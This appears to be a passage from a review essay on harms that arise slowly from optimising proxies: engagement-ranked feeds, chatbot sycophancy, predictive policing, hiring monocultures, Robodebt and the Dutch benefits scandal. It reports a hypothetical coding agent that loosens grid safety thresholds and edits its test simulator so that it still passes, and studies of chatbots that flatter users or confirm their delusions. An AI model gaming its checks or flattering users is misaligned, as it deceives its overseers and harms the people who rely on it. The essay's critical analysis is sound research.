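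Donald Hobson, another commenter, expected trial and error to limit the damage. A system controlling traffic lights might send drivers round in circles so that they didn't count as part of a jam, and a system rewarded for low crime figures might make the crime report form longer. People would soon notice both tricks. The system would need many failures and corrections before it found a method that nobody noticed, and by then people would have become more careful about where they used it. Hobson concluded that the harm would be no greater than that of modern capitalism.

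Hobson's example also supports the opposite conclusion. Each correction removes a form of cheating that people can detect and leaves the ones they can't. A city that keeps patching its system while rewarding low crime figures is in effect selecting for cheating that it will miss. Hobson is probably right about systems that fail often and in public. His argument is weaker when the system's owner profits from the failure, as with a feed that keeps people watching, because the owner has little reason to look for it.

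Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, accept that people can usually fix a particular failure once they have identified it, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. In one of their examples, a power company uses a highly capable coding agent to manage its grid software, and rewards it for having few outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. It scores very well on both measures until the grid suffers a catastrophic blackout.

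Marklund and colleagues also estimate how much designers would have to specify beforehand to prevent such outcomes. Because most outcomes will turn out to be unattainable, designers would have to identify many safe ones, and the total is roughly the information needed to identify one multiplied by the number required. For a coding agent, they suggest terabytes of information per outcome and millions or even billions of outcomes. Their basic theorem assumes that the agent can't use what it knows about how good one outcome is to judge any other. This is far too pessimistic, since a person who objects to one blackout will object to the next. They relax this assumption only in part, by letting the agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. The theorem also concerns an agent that is extremely good at achieving its goals, so it applies less to the systems of 2026 than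 to those that may follow.

### Remedies and their limits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that people can avoid the bad ending in their model by forbidding the system to change anything that the proxy omits. Any gain in the proxy would then be a real gain, because nothing else would have changed. But this rule is hard to enforce, because the omitted attributes may be numerous and unknown, and even when it works it can rule out larger gains. In the worked example, the rule would hold c at 7 and leave a and b with the 2 units they already share, so people would be safe at 4.65 but would never reach 5.20.

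People could also keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ), which is roughly how much true value people get by putting slightly more resources into it. At regular intervals, people put the most sensitive attributes in the proxy and let the system run for a short time. At (1, 1, 7), a and b each have a sensitivity of 0.50 and c has a sensitivity of 0.19, so the proxy should contain a and b. At (3, 3, 3), all three sensitivities are 0.29. Any further shift from c to a and b would make c the most sensitive, so c would then belong in the proxy.

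This guarantees improvement only under three strict conditions. The system must not waste resources, because if it could destroy a great deal of c for a tiny gain in a, the only safe order would be to switch it off at once. It must not stop people from changing its instructions. It must also not change the world too quickly for them to react, which looks hard to ensure when, as the previous section described, new models arrive every few months and rules take years.

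Neth raises a more basic difficulty. People can't know when c has become important unless they measure c and its contribution to true value, and they adopted a proxy because they couldn't measure these. Using several proxies at once helps, but they may all omit the same thing.

He suggests a more modest rule of stopping as soon as things get worse and then looking for a better proxy. People would need to know only whether true value was going up or down. Even that can be difficult, because harm may appear late or have another cause. Suppose that in the worked example the system adds half a unit to both a and b at each step, and people learn the true value two steps late. The first decline comes at (3.5, 3.5, 2). By the time people learn of it, the system has reached (4.5, 4.5, 0), and stopping can no longer preserve any of the third quantity.

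People could instead limit from the start how far a system pursues its proxy. Developers already do this in training by keeping a model close to an earlier version of itself or by stopping early. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, even very little information about what people want is enough for there to be a proxy that does better than the starting point when pursued to a limited extent. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The theorem doesn't show how to find the proxy or the limit. They leave open whether continual updating could prevent catastrophe without giving up so much capability.

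A limit also costs money. In the worked example, a company that stopped at (3, 3, 3) would have a proxy score of 3.46, while a competitor that carried on would have 4.24. If the proxy is revenue, the company that stopped earns about 18% less, so a voluntary limit is unlikely to last unless competitors have to observe it too.

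## Feeds and chatbots tuned for attention and approval

Social media companies tune their feeds to hold attention, and AI companies tune their chatbots partly to win approval. Attention and approval are proxies that leave out things users care about, such as whether a post informed them or whether advice turned out well. Unlike the mathematical models in the previous section, studies of both kinds of system provide evidence from real use.

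### How a feed learns from its users

Suppose someone stops scrolling to read an angry post about a politician. The platform records the pause. Its ranking program, trained on a vast number of such records, estimates how likely this person is to react to each post it could show next and puts the likeliest ones at the top. The person reacts to some of them, and the platform adds those reactions to its data.

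Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, report that in April 2023 Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, replies and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. A platform has to combine such predictions into one score, typically by giving each a weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reply counts ten times as much as a like. A calm post that 10% of readers would like and 1% would answer scores 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20. An infuriating post that 4% would like and 3% would answer scores 0.04 + 10 × 0.03 = 0.34, so it ranks higher, although fewer readers would like it.

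People then adapt to the ranking. Li and colleagues cite research in which users who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage later expressed more of it. Publishers and politicians can also see which of their posts spread, and they have good reason to write more like them. The ranking therefore affects what people write as well as what they see, and the effect on writing is much harder to measure.

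### What Twitter's ranking selected

A feed may be full of angry posts because of the ranking or because the user chose to follow angry people. Milli and colleagues designed their audit to separate the two causes. They recruited 806 Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023 and collected two sets of tweets for each user: the first ten that the engagement ranking would have shown them and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

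Milli and colleagues found that tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the ratings vary. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a typical tweet from the ranked feed would be angrier than about 68% of the tweets in the chronological one. The ranked tweets also expressed more hostility toward the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD), and participants felt somewhat worse about those opponents after reading the tweets (0.17 SD).

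They also asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like these. People slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall (0.06 SD), but for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed (−0.18 SD). Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking, so for political content, the ranking improved the proxy while giving people less of what they said they wanted.

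One remedy is to ask people what they want to see and rank by that. When Milli and colleagues did this with the roughly twenty tweets they had for each person, the resulting feed was less angry and less partisan. But almost all of the improvement came from showing fewer tweets by the other side and less hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward opponents stayed about the same. People's stated preferences are themselves a proxy, and in politics they seem to include not hearing from the other side. A variant that put the more civil of two equally wanted tweets first greatly reduced hostile content without narrowing the feed in this way.

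The audit was a snapshot of a few tweets per person, and the participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall. It shows what the ranking selected and how people felt immediately afterward, but not whether those feelings lasted.

### Experiments that changed people's feeds

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, a study that later appeared in *Science*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed what 1,256 X users saw in their feeds for a week. In the summer of 2024, the participants installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds as they loaded. A language model scored each political post for eight warning signs, such as hostility toward the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged any post with at least four. In one experiment, the extension pushed flagged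 posts far down the feed for half the participants. In the other, it added more flagged posts.

Participants rated their feelings toward supporters of the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer flagged posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to roughly three years of the rise in hostility between American parties, but both intervals nearly reach zero, and the final survey took place the day after the experiment ended. While people were reading, their anger also rose or fell by about five points out of 100, but the final survey found no significant change in emotions.

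Neither experiment significantly changed how much people used X. If that result holds, a platform could make its feed less hostile without losing much activity. However, the trial was too small to settle this. People shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96% in the control group. The difference could be chance, but a real fall of that size, about a sixth, would worry any company that sells advertising.

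The most informative experiment on X's own ranking is *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned active US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the study tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

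Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one shifted opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of views about policy and current news (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25.2% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who did not. Switching did not detectably change their party loyalty or their hostility toward the other party.

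Switching off the algorithmic feed had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because of the accounts people follow while using it. The algorithmic feed contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological one and 27% more from political activists. People who had just moved to it began following more conservative activists, and accounts they follow stay in their feed under either setting. By the end of the study, the chronological feeds of people who had moved to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not.

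The weakness in this explanation is that people had chosen their original settings themselves, although the researchers assigned the feeds at random. Someone who turns off a default may react differently to being put back on it. The pattern held when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded traits such as a desire for control.

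The direction of the shift probably depends on the platform, its owner and the year. That matters less for slow failure than the fact that a user who dislikes the effect can't undo it by changing the setting. Requiring platforms to offer a chronological feed, a popular proposal, may do little for people who have already spent years with the algorithm.

X's ranking still worked much the same way more than a year later. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days in November 2024. On each account, a language model read both feeds while playing a user with a fixed personality based on census and survey data. The algorithmic feed again contained more toxic, polarizing and right-leaning posts. Because the users were programs, the audit can't show how these posts affected people.

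### Why the 2020 trials found so little

The largest experiments on feeds seem to contradict this. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for up to three months. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes, although people spent much less time on the platforms. A companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut by about a third the content that 23,377 users saw from sources that shared their politics. It found no measurable change in any of eight attitudes.

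These careful trials count against the idea that feeds rapidly radicalise everyone who uses them. But they tested switching the algorithm off, which also had no effect on X. During the trial, someone who had used Facebook for ten years kept the friends and pages they had already added with the algorithm's help.

The chronological feed was not clearly healthier either. Guess and colleagues report that it contained more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, though less uncivil content on Facebook. A trial that removes some harmful posts and adds others may find no overall effect even if both kinds of post affect users.

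Every experiment of this type, including those that found effects, has a more basic limit. When a few thousand people change feeds and everyone else stays where they are, publishers have no reason to write differently, so the participants see the same supply of posts in a different order. If engagement ranking does most of its harm by making newspapers and politicians angrier, the treatment and control groups are both exposed to that harm, and comparing them can't reveal it.

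Researchers can only simulate what would happen if everybody switched to a chronological feed. In one model, from *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), the switch reduced engagement by an average of 1.5 retweets per user and spread attention more evenly across the accounts people already followed. Engagement rose in about a third of the simulated runs. The model tracks retweets, so it doesn't show whether the switch would change people's political opinions.

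Together, the experiments suggest that engagement ranking selects angrier content than people say they want and can shift some opinions modestly within weeks. They don't show whether small shifts add up, fade or level off over ten years. Scenarios running to 2046 depend heavily on which of these happens.

### How a chatbot learns to please

A chatbot begins as a language model that has learned to predict text. Developers then collect judgements from people, often by showing them two answers to the same question and asking which is better. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these judgements. Finally, the developers adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

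In the standard version, the reward model gives every answer a score r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Suppose people choose a flattering answer over a candid one 60% of the time. The difference in scores is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or 0.405. In theory, full training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e^(0.405 ÷ β), where β is how strongly the developers hold the model to its earlier behaviour. With β at 1, a model that used to flatter half the time would flatter 60% of the time, matching the raters. With β at 0.1, the same preference raises the odds almost 58-fold, and the model flatters 98% of the time.

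Actual training is less lopsided because people also reward accuracy and developers use other signals, such as examples generated from written principles. But the calculation shows how a chatbot can learn sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice, even though hardly any rater would ask for it.

The best-known case is from April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signals that limited sycophancy. Its pre-release tests had looked good, and early users seemed to like the update. Some of its own testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy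 and went ahead. The fault was exaggerated and OpenAI corrected it quickly, but a model that was only a little too agreeable would probably have stayed in place.

Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, those who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that tracks only ratings and return visits would count this harm as an improvement. The experiments measured participants' intentions shortly afterward, not whether they had reconciled with the other person a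 month later.

A chatbot might influence its users more strongly than a feed does. Li and colleagues argue that a chatbot can write a new answer instead of choosing among existing posts, can learn from a user's explanation of why they disliked an earlier answer, and may remember both the answer and the explanation in later sessions. They call this feedback-loop tightening and present it as a hypothesis. Nobody has compared how strongly chatbots and feeds influence their users.

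### Rare patterns in ordinary conversations

Experiments can show that sycophancy is harmful in a controlled setting, but not how often it causes harm in everyday use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful patterns in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

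Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript seldom reveals a person's true values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They used language models to screen the conversations and grade the relevant ones.

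| Type | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The chatbot leaves a small factual error uncorrected | It validates a questionable belief | It confirms a delusion or supplies invented information |
| Outsourced value judgements | The user occasionally asks its opinion | The user regularly asks it who is right or wrong | The user trusts only its moral guidance |
| Outsourced actions | The user asks for advice on minor decisions | The user regularly hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in many areas of life |

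The most common severe type was the potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two types were rarer at the severe level, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

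The false belief usually started with the user, who suspected, for example, that their family was spying on them and asked the chatbot whether they were right. The chatbot agreed emphatically, and the user came back with a more elaborate version. In other conversations, the chatbot wrote complete romantic messages, which users apparently sent unchanged.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, people seemed to have adopted a false belief and often acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, they had taken an action that didn't fit their values. Some of these people regretted sending a message the chatbot had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". Most of those who had adopted a false belief expressed no regret.

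In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the study found that those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which people had apparently come to believe something false. People who don't notice that they have been deceived have no reason to give a thumbs-down for it. Approval fell below average only when people had acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs, which many of them noticed and regretted.

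Training on ratings doesn't necessarily make chatbots steadily worse. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used an ordinary Anthropic reward model to choose among them. The chosen answers were disempowering about as often as the full set. So at least one company's reward model did not simply reproduce the users' bias, although it didn't correct it either.

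### One rate multiplied by many conversations

Sharma and colleagues assume a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. Even at a rate of one in 1,300 (0.076%), 76,000 of those conversations would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

The sampling error is slight. With 1.5 million conversations, the 95% interval runs from about 0.072% to 0.080%, or 72,000 to 80,000 conversations a day. Other sources of error are far larger:

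- Claude's users and behaviour may not be typical. If another chatbot's rate were a third as high, the number would be about 25,000, and if it were three times as high, 228,000.
- The screening step missed roughly a tenth of the conversations it should have kept, which would make the true number somewhat higher.
- The grading model may have flagged harmless conversations. If it wrongly called just one in 2,000 of them severe, those mistakes alone would account for about 50,000 of the 76,000.

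Sharma and colleagues checked the grading model against human ratings, and over 95% of its grades were within one level of the human grade. But this check can't rule out an error as rare as one in 2,000. A chatbot of this size probably has between the low tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of such conversations every day. The number of people having them may be lower, because somebody in a crisis may have several in one evening.

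The trend is even less certain than the level. In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. New Claude models came out shortly before that rise, but the increase continued gradually over several months. Perhaps people had become more willing to confide in a chatbot. Better models may also have made fewer ordinary errors for users to complain about, so personal conversations made up more of the rated sample.

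Sharma and colleagues connect their findings to gradual disempowerment. They argue that before AI systems replace people, people who work with chatbots will compete with people who work alone. If those with chatbots win because they are faster, but leave the value judgements to the chatbot, important work could drift away from what people value. This plausibly links private conversations to loss of influence, but the study offers little evidence for the link. About 40% of the conversations were about software development, and these showed very little disempowerment potential.

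### Companions and loneliness

Some people use chatbots mainly for company. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues classed as showing moderate or severe attachment, people most often used the chatbot as a substitute therapist, and also frequently as a romantic partner. Many of these people benefit from it. Li and colleagues cite studies in which people who used an AI companion over a week felt less lonely after their sessions.

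Someone who feels briefly better after each conversation with a companion chatbot can still be worse off after a year, because feeling better gives them less reason to call a friend. The conversations could also improve a person's life over that time, by giving them practice if they are shy or getting them through a bad month.

The longest well-known randomised trial of chatbot use lasted only four weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. But the trial did not randomise the amount of use, so it doesn't show that heavy use caused these differences. It also had no group without a chatbot,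 so it could not show whether using one was better than not using one.

The harm from relying on a chatbot probably depends on how much support a person has from other people. In the conversations with moderate or severe reliance on Claude, most users seemed to have some human support, though with gaps, while about a quarter had lost or rejected nearly all of it. A companion chatbot could fill a gap for most of these users but be the only regular contact for the more isolated quarter, so any change to the product would be much more serious for them. Some people regard a model as a partner and lose it when the company retires it.

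### Measurements worth repeating

Sycophancy scores for each new model would be the cheapest series to maintain. A tester can ask a model each factual question twice, once neutrally and once after stating a wrong opinion, and count how often the answer changes. Some developers already publish such results when they release a model, but they use their own tests, so the figures are useful mainly for comparing successive models from the same company. To compare companies, an outside group would have to ask every model the same questions and keep some of them secret so that developers couldn't train on them.

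The rates in *Who's in Charge?* would be more informative, because they describe actual use. Sharma and colleagues have published their grading instructions, so OpenAI or Google could use them to grade conversations with its own chatbot. Each new round should also regrade some old conversations, since a change in the grading model could otherwise look like a change in users. Companies should also track the difference in thumbs-up rates between harmful and ordinary conversations. If it shrank, ratings would have become safer to train on.

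Researchers could repeat the audit of feeds by Milli and colleagues every year on several platforms, tracking how much users value the political posts that the ranking picks compared with those in a chronological feed. On Twitter in 2023, users valued the ranked posts 0.18 standard deviations less. A gap near zero would suggest that the platform had started to take account of what its users say they want.

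All of these series depend on access to data. Meta's cooperation made the 2020 trials possible, but it also meant that the company under study had a part in them. Gauthier and colleagues avoided that problem by working without X, but had to rely on most participants' own reports that they had stayed on the assigned feed. Morosini and colleagues note that outside auditors can usually only give a system inputs and observe its outputs. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request internal data from the largest platforms. The number of requests that platforms grant, and how long they take, would show whether that right works in practice. If access shrinks, a lack of published evidence of harm will become a weaker reason to think that no harm exists.

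## Automated decisions that repeat and reinforce their own errors

When a program that screens job applications or checks benefit claims misjudges someone, that person may lose an income. Every large organisation makes some mistakes of this kind. These mistakes become entrenched when a system learns from data that its own decisions produced, when many organisations rely on the same model, or when the person judged has no workable way to appeal.

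### Records that confirm themselves

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police records show 11 crimes in the first and 10 in the second. Each day the police send their only patrol to the district with more recorded crimes, where it finds and records one more. The first district gets every patrol, so after 100 days it has 111 recorded crimes and the second still has 10. The first district's share of recorded crime has risen from 52% to 92%. Anyone who checked the records would conclude that the prediction of more crime in the first district had been right every day.

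*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses a gentler rule, in which each district's chance of a patrol visit equals its share of the records. A district with 52% of the records has a 52% chance of a visit. The paper treats the records as balls in an urn, with one colour for each district. Each draw sends the patrol to the district matching the ball's colour, and any crime found there adds another ball of that colour. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn and know how it behaves in the long run.

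If crime is equal, the first district's share settles at a value drawn at random from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting counts. With counts of 11 and 10, the share ends up between about 32% and 73% in 95% of cases. So the gentler rule doesn't push steadily toward the first district, but the police never learn that the districts are equal. A small difference in actual crime makes the problem worse. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other, the second district eventually gets all the patrols, although it should get only 52% in proportion to its crime.

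Residents also report crimes, whether or not a patrol is nearby, and their reports can make the allocation of patrols much less skewed. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use. Splitting patrols in proportion to those estimates would have sent 57% to the first district. When the simulated police learned only from what patrols found, they ended up sending every patrol there. When residents' reports count as much as patrols' findings, the formula in the paper gives about 60%.

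One proposed correction is to discard some of the records that patrols generate. If the police visit one district on 90% of days and another on the remaining 10%, they should discard 90% of the crimes patrols record in the first district and 10% of those they record in the second. If the districts have equal crime, both then add records at the same rate, because 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. The police could also keep every record and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled places. In simulations, the correction brought the urn model to the true split of crime between districts, and the predictions of PredPol, a commercial policing program, fluctuated around that split.

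Ensign and colleagues assume that patrols and residents record crime at its true rate, and they concede that the remedy may fail where this is false. The evidence from actual policing is also weaker than the mathematical argument. In a Los Angeles trial, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) compared patrols directed by an algorithm with those directed by human analysts and found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests. Two of the three had co-founded PredPol. The trial also can't show whether the analysts used equally distorted records.

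An employer finds out how well someone works only after hiring them, and a bank finds out whether someone repays only after lending to them. If a program making these decisions wrongly accepts applicants of a certain kind, the bad results will show up in its data, but if it wrongly rejects them, it gets no data that would reveal the mistake.

### Many employers, one model

In a monoculture, many organisations rely on the same model or data, so they make the same mistakes about the same people. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 30% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If all ten use one model, the chance is 30%. In both cases, each employer is equally accurate and good applicants receive an average of three wrongful rejections out of ten. An auditor who examined the employers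 one at a time would therefore see no difference.

Using models from different companies gives less protection against shared errors than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, where each question had three wrong answers, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Errors coincided more often among models from the same company, but also among more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Models' errors may therefore become more alike as the models improve.

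Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms chose independently, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. The 20% figure isn't an estimate of wrongful exclusion, because all the firms had the same job description and some of these applicants may have been poorly suited to the job.

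*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) examined when in training the agreement arises. Open models from ten providers each chose between two invented job candidates. Before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, at least nine of the ten models rejected the same candidate in 5.6% of cases. After post-training, they did so in 17.3%. If each model had chosen by coin toss, the figure would have been about 1%.

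Most of that increase may be good for employers, because it came from the models giving more weight to skills, degrees and past jobs. The age gap is harder to defend. Near-universal rejection affected 20.1% of candidates whose graduation dates implied they were at least 45, compared with 14.5% of those aged 35 or younger. The study used short synthetic profiles and fairly small models, so the percentages may not hold for the systems employers buy.

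### Four million real applications

The best evidence from real hiring comes from pymetrics, a company whose software scores applicants on how they play a set of online games. For each job, the company trains the software on how at least 50 current employees play the games, so people the employer has already chosen set the standard for applicants. The software also reuses an applicant's results for 330 days, so someone who played badly because of a fever could be judged on that result by several employers.

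*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The screening software declined to recommend 41.8% of applications on average, and employers typically reject those without further review. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for none. The figure would have been about 3% if the software had screened out each application independently at the average rate. Among those who applied for ten, 4% were recommended for none, also more than chance would produce.

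For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies that did not all rely on one screening company. The share of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce. The two sets of jobs differed in several ways, but the contrast supports the idea that the shared screener caused the excess of applicants rejected everywhere.

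When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of pymetrics' models, every applicant passed at least 52. But people apply for only some jobs, and could still be rejected for all of them. In a simulation of wider but realistic job searches, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if decisions were independent.

The study also shows how an average can hide discrimination. US regulators look more closely when one racial group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, which easily passes that test. But when each position was tested separately, 10.6% of positions failed for Black applicants, and about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. Most applicants had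 not stated their race, so Bommasani and colleagues expect the true figures to be higher.

### Does monoculture leave more people out?

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) think it is mostly a mistake to worry that shared hiring algorithms will exclude people from work. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking. A firm that loses its first choice to a rival moves on to the next candidate, so rejection by one firm does not mean rejection by all. They add that a shared algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and remove.

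Other work on hiring also suggests this. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes from a mathematical model that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. In the simulations by Kim and colleagues, applicants who were hired got employers they liked better when all firms used one model, though the firms hired fewer of the strongest applicants.

This is a good answer where the number of places is fixed. It is much weaker for benefits or medical treatment, since an office that wrongly refuses one claimant doesn't pay somebody else instead. It also applies only to the number of people left out at one moment. If firms share a ranking for years, the same people could end up at the bottom every time, whereas varied rankings would change who is left out.

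Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. Several different algorithms can use more information than one, and a single algorithm tends to favour familiar kinds of candidate over those it has little information about. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier research showing that equally accurate models can disagree about the same person, so two firms could in principle use different models without either hiring worse people.

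### Robodebt

Appeals should catch the errors that an automated system misses, but they work poorly when the person judged has to prove the program wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how serious this failure can become.

Australians on benefits reported their income every fortnight. From 2016, the government's program took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with those reports. Suppose a shop worker earned A$26,000 in six months, lost her job, and then claimed benefits for six months while truthfully reporting no income. The program would assign A$1,000 to every fortnight and wrongly count A$13,000 as unreported income.

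The calculation was simple arithmetic under a fixed rule, with no machine learning. The harm came from the authority the government gave the result. Staff had previously checked such discrepancies themselves, often by asking employers. Under the new system, recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier, and if they didn't, the government used the average. The number of notices rose from about 20,000 a year to up to 20,000 a week.

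People who appealed often won. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. Each ruling settled only one person's case. The department kept the scheme running and did not challenge the rulings at a higher level, where the outcome would have been public. The scheme ended in November 2019, when the government conceded a test case brought by Deanna Amato and the Federal Court declared her debt unlawful.

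In 2020 the Australian government settled with 400,000 people, agreeing to repay more than A$720 million and pay A$112 million in compensation, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that the welfare debt scheme was "neither fair nor legal" and had caused at least three known suicides. The commission's evidence led the victims to reopen their case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

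A court approved that settlement in June 2026, and the total cost has passed A$2.4 billion, SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports. The company that financed the lawsuit has appealed over its share (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). In September the government was preparing a law to exempt the compensation of about 125,000 people from tax and income tests, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Without the exemption, compensation for false debts could have reduced people's welfare payments.

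Australia also opened a new appeals tribunal in October 2024. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal data in significant automated decisions. In late 2024, the government began consulting on a common legal framework for automated decisions across government, which the royal commission had called for.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

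The Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents between about 2005 and 2019. The state paid parents an advance toward the cost of childcare. If a form lacked a signature, or a parent had failed to pay a small part of the fee, the authority could demand the whole year's benefit back, often tens of thousands of euros. It refused payment plans to many parents it labelled fraudsters, and families lost their savings and homes.

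From 2013 the authority used a self-learning program to score applications for risk, and officials checked those with high scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the program raised the scores of applicants without Dutch nationality. Officials saw the score but not the reasons for it, so they could not tell a parent why she was under suspicion.

Dutch parents could appeal, but for years the highest court for such cases upheld the all-or-nothing repayments. It reversed its position in October 2019, after journalists, members of parliament and a few lawyers exposed the practice. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the following month.

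The government promised each recognised victim at least €30,000, and the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for discriminatory processing. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and was still assessing claims for further losses. It had also opened a public register of the algorithms that government bodies use.

Both governments eventually ended the practice and paid the victims, but the Australian scheme lasted more than three years and the Dutch one about fourteen. Victims in both countries also had something concrete to contest, a letter demanding a particular sum. By contrast, a rejected job applicant usually gets a polite email and may never learn that a program made the decision.

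### Hiring and medical claims in court

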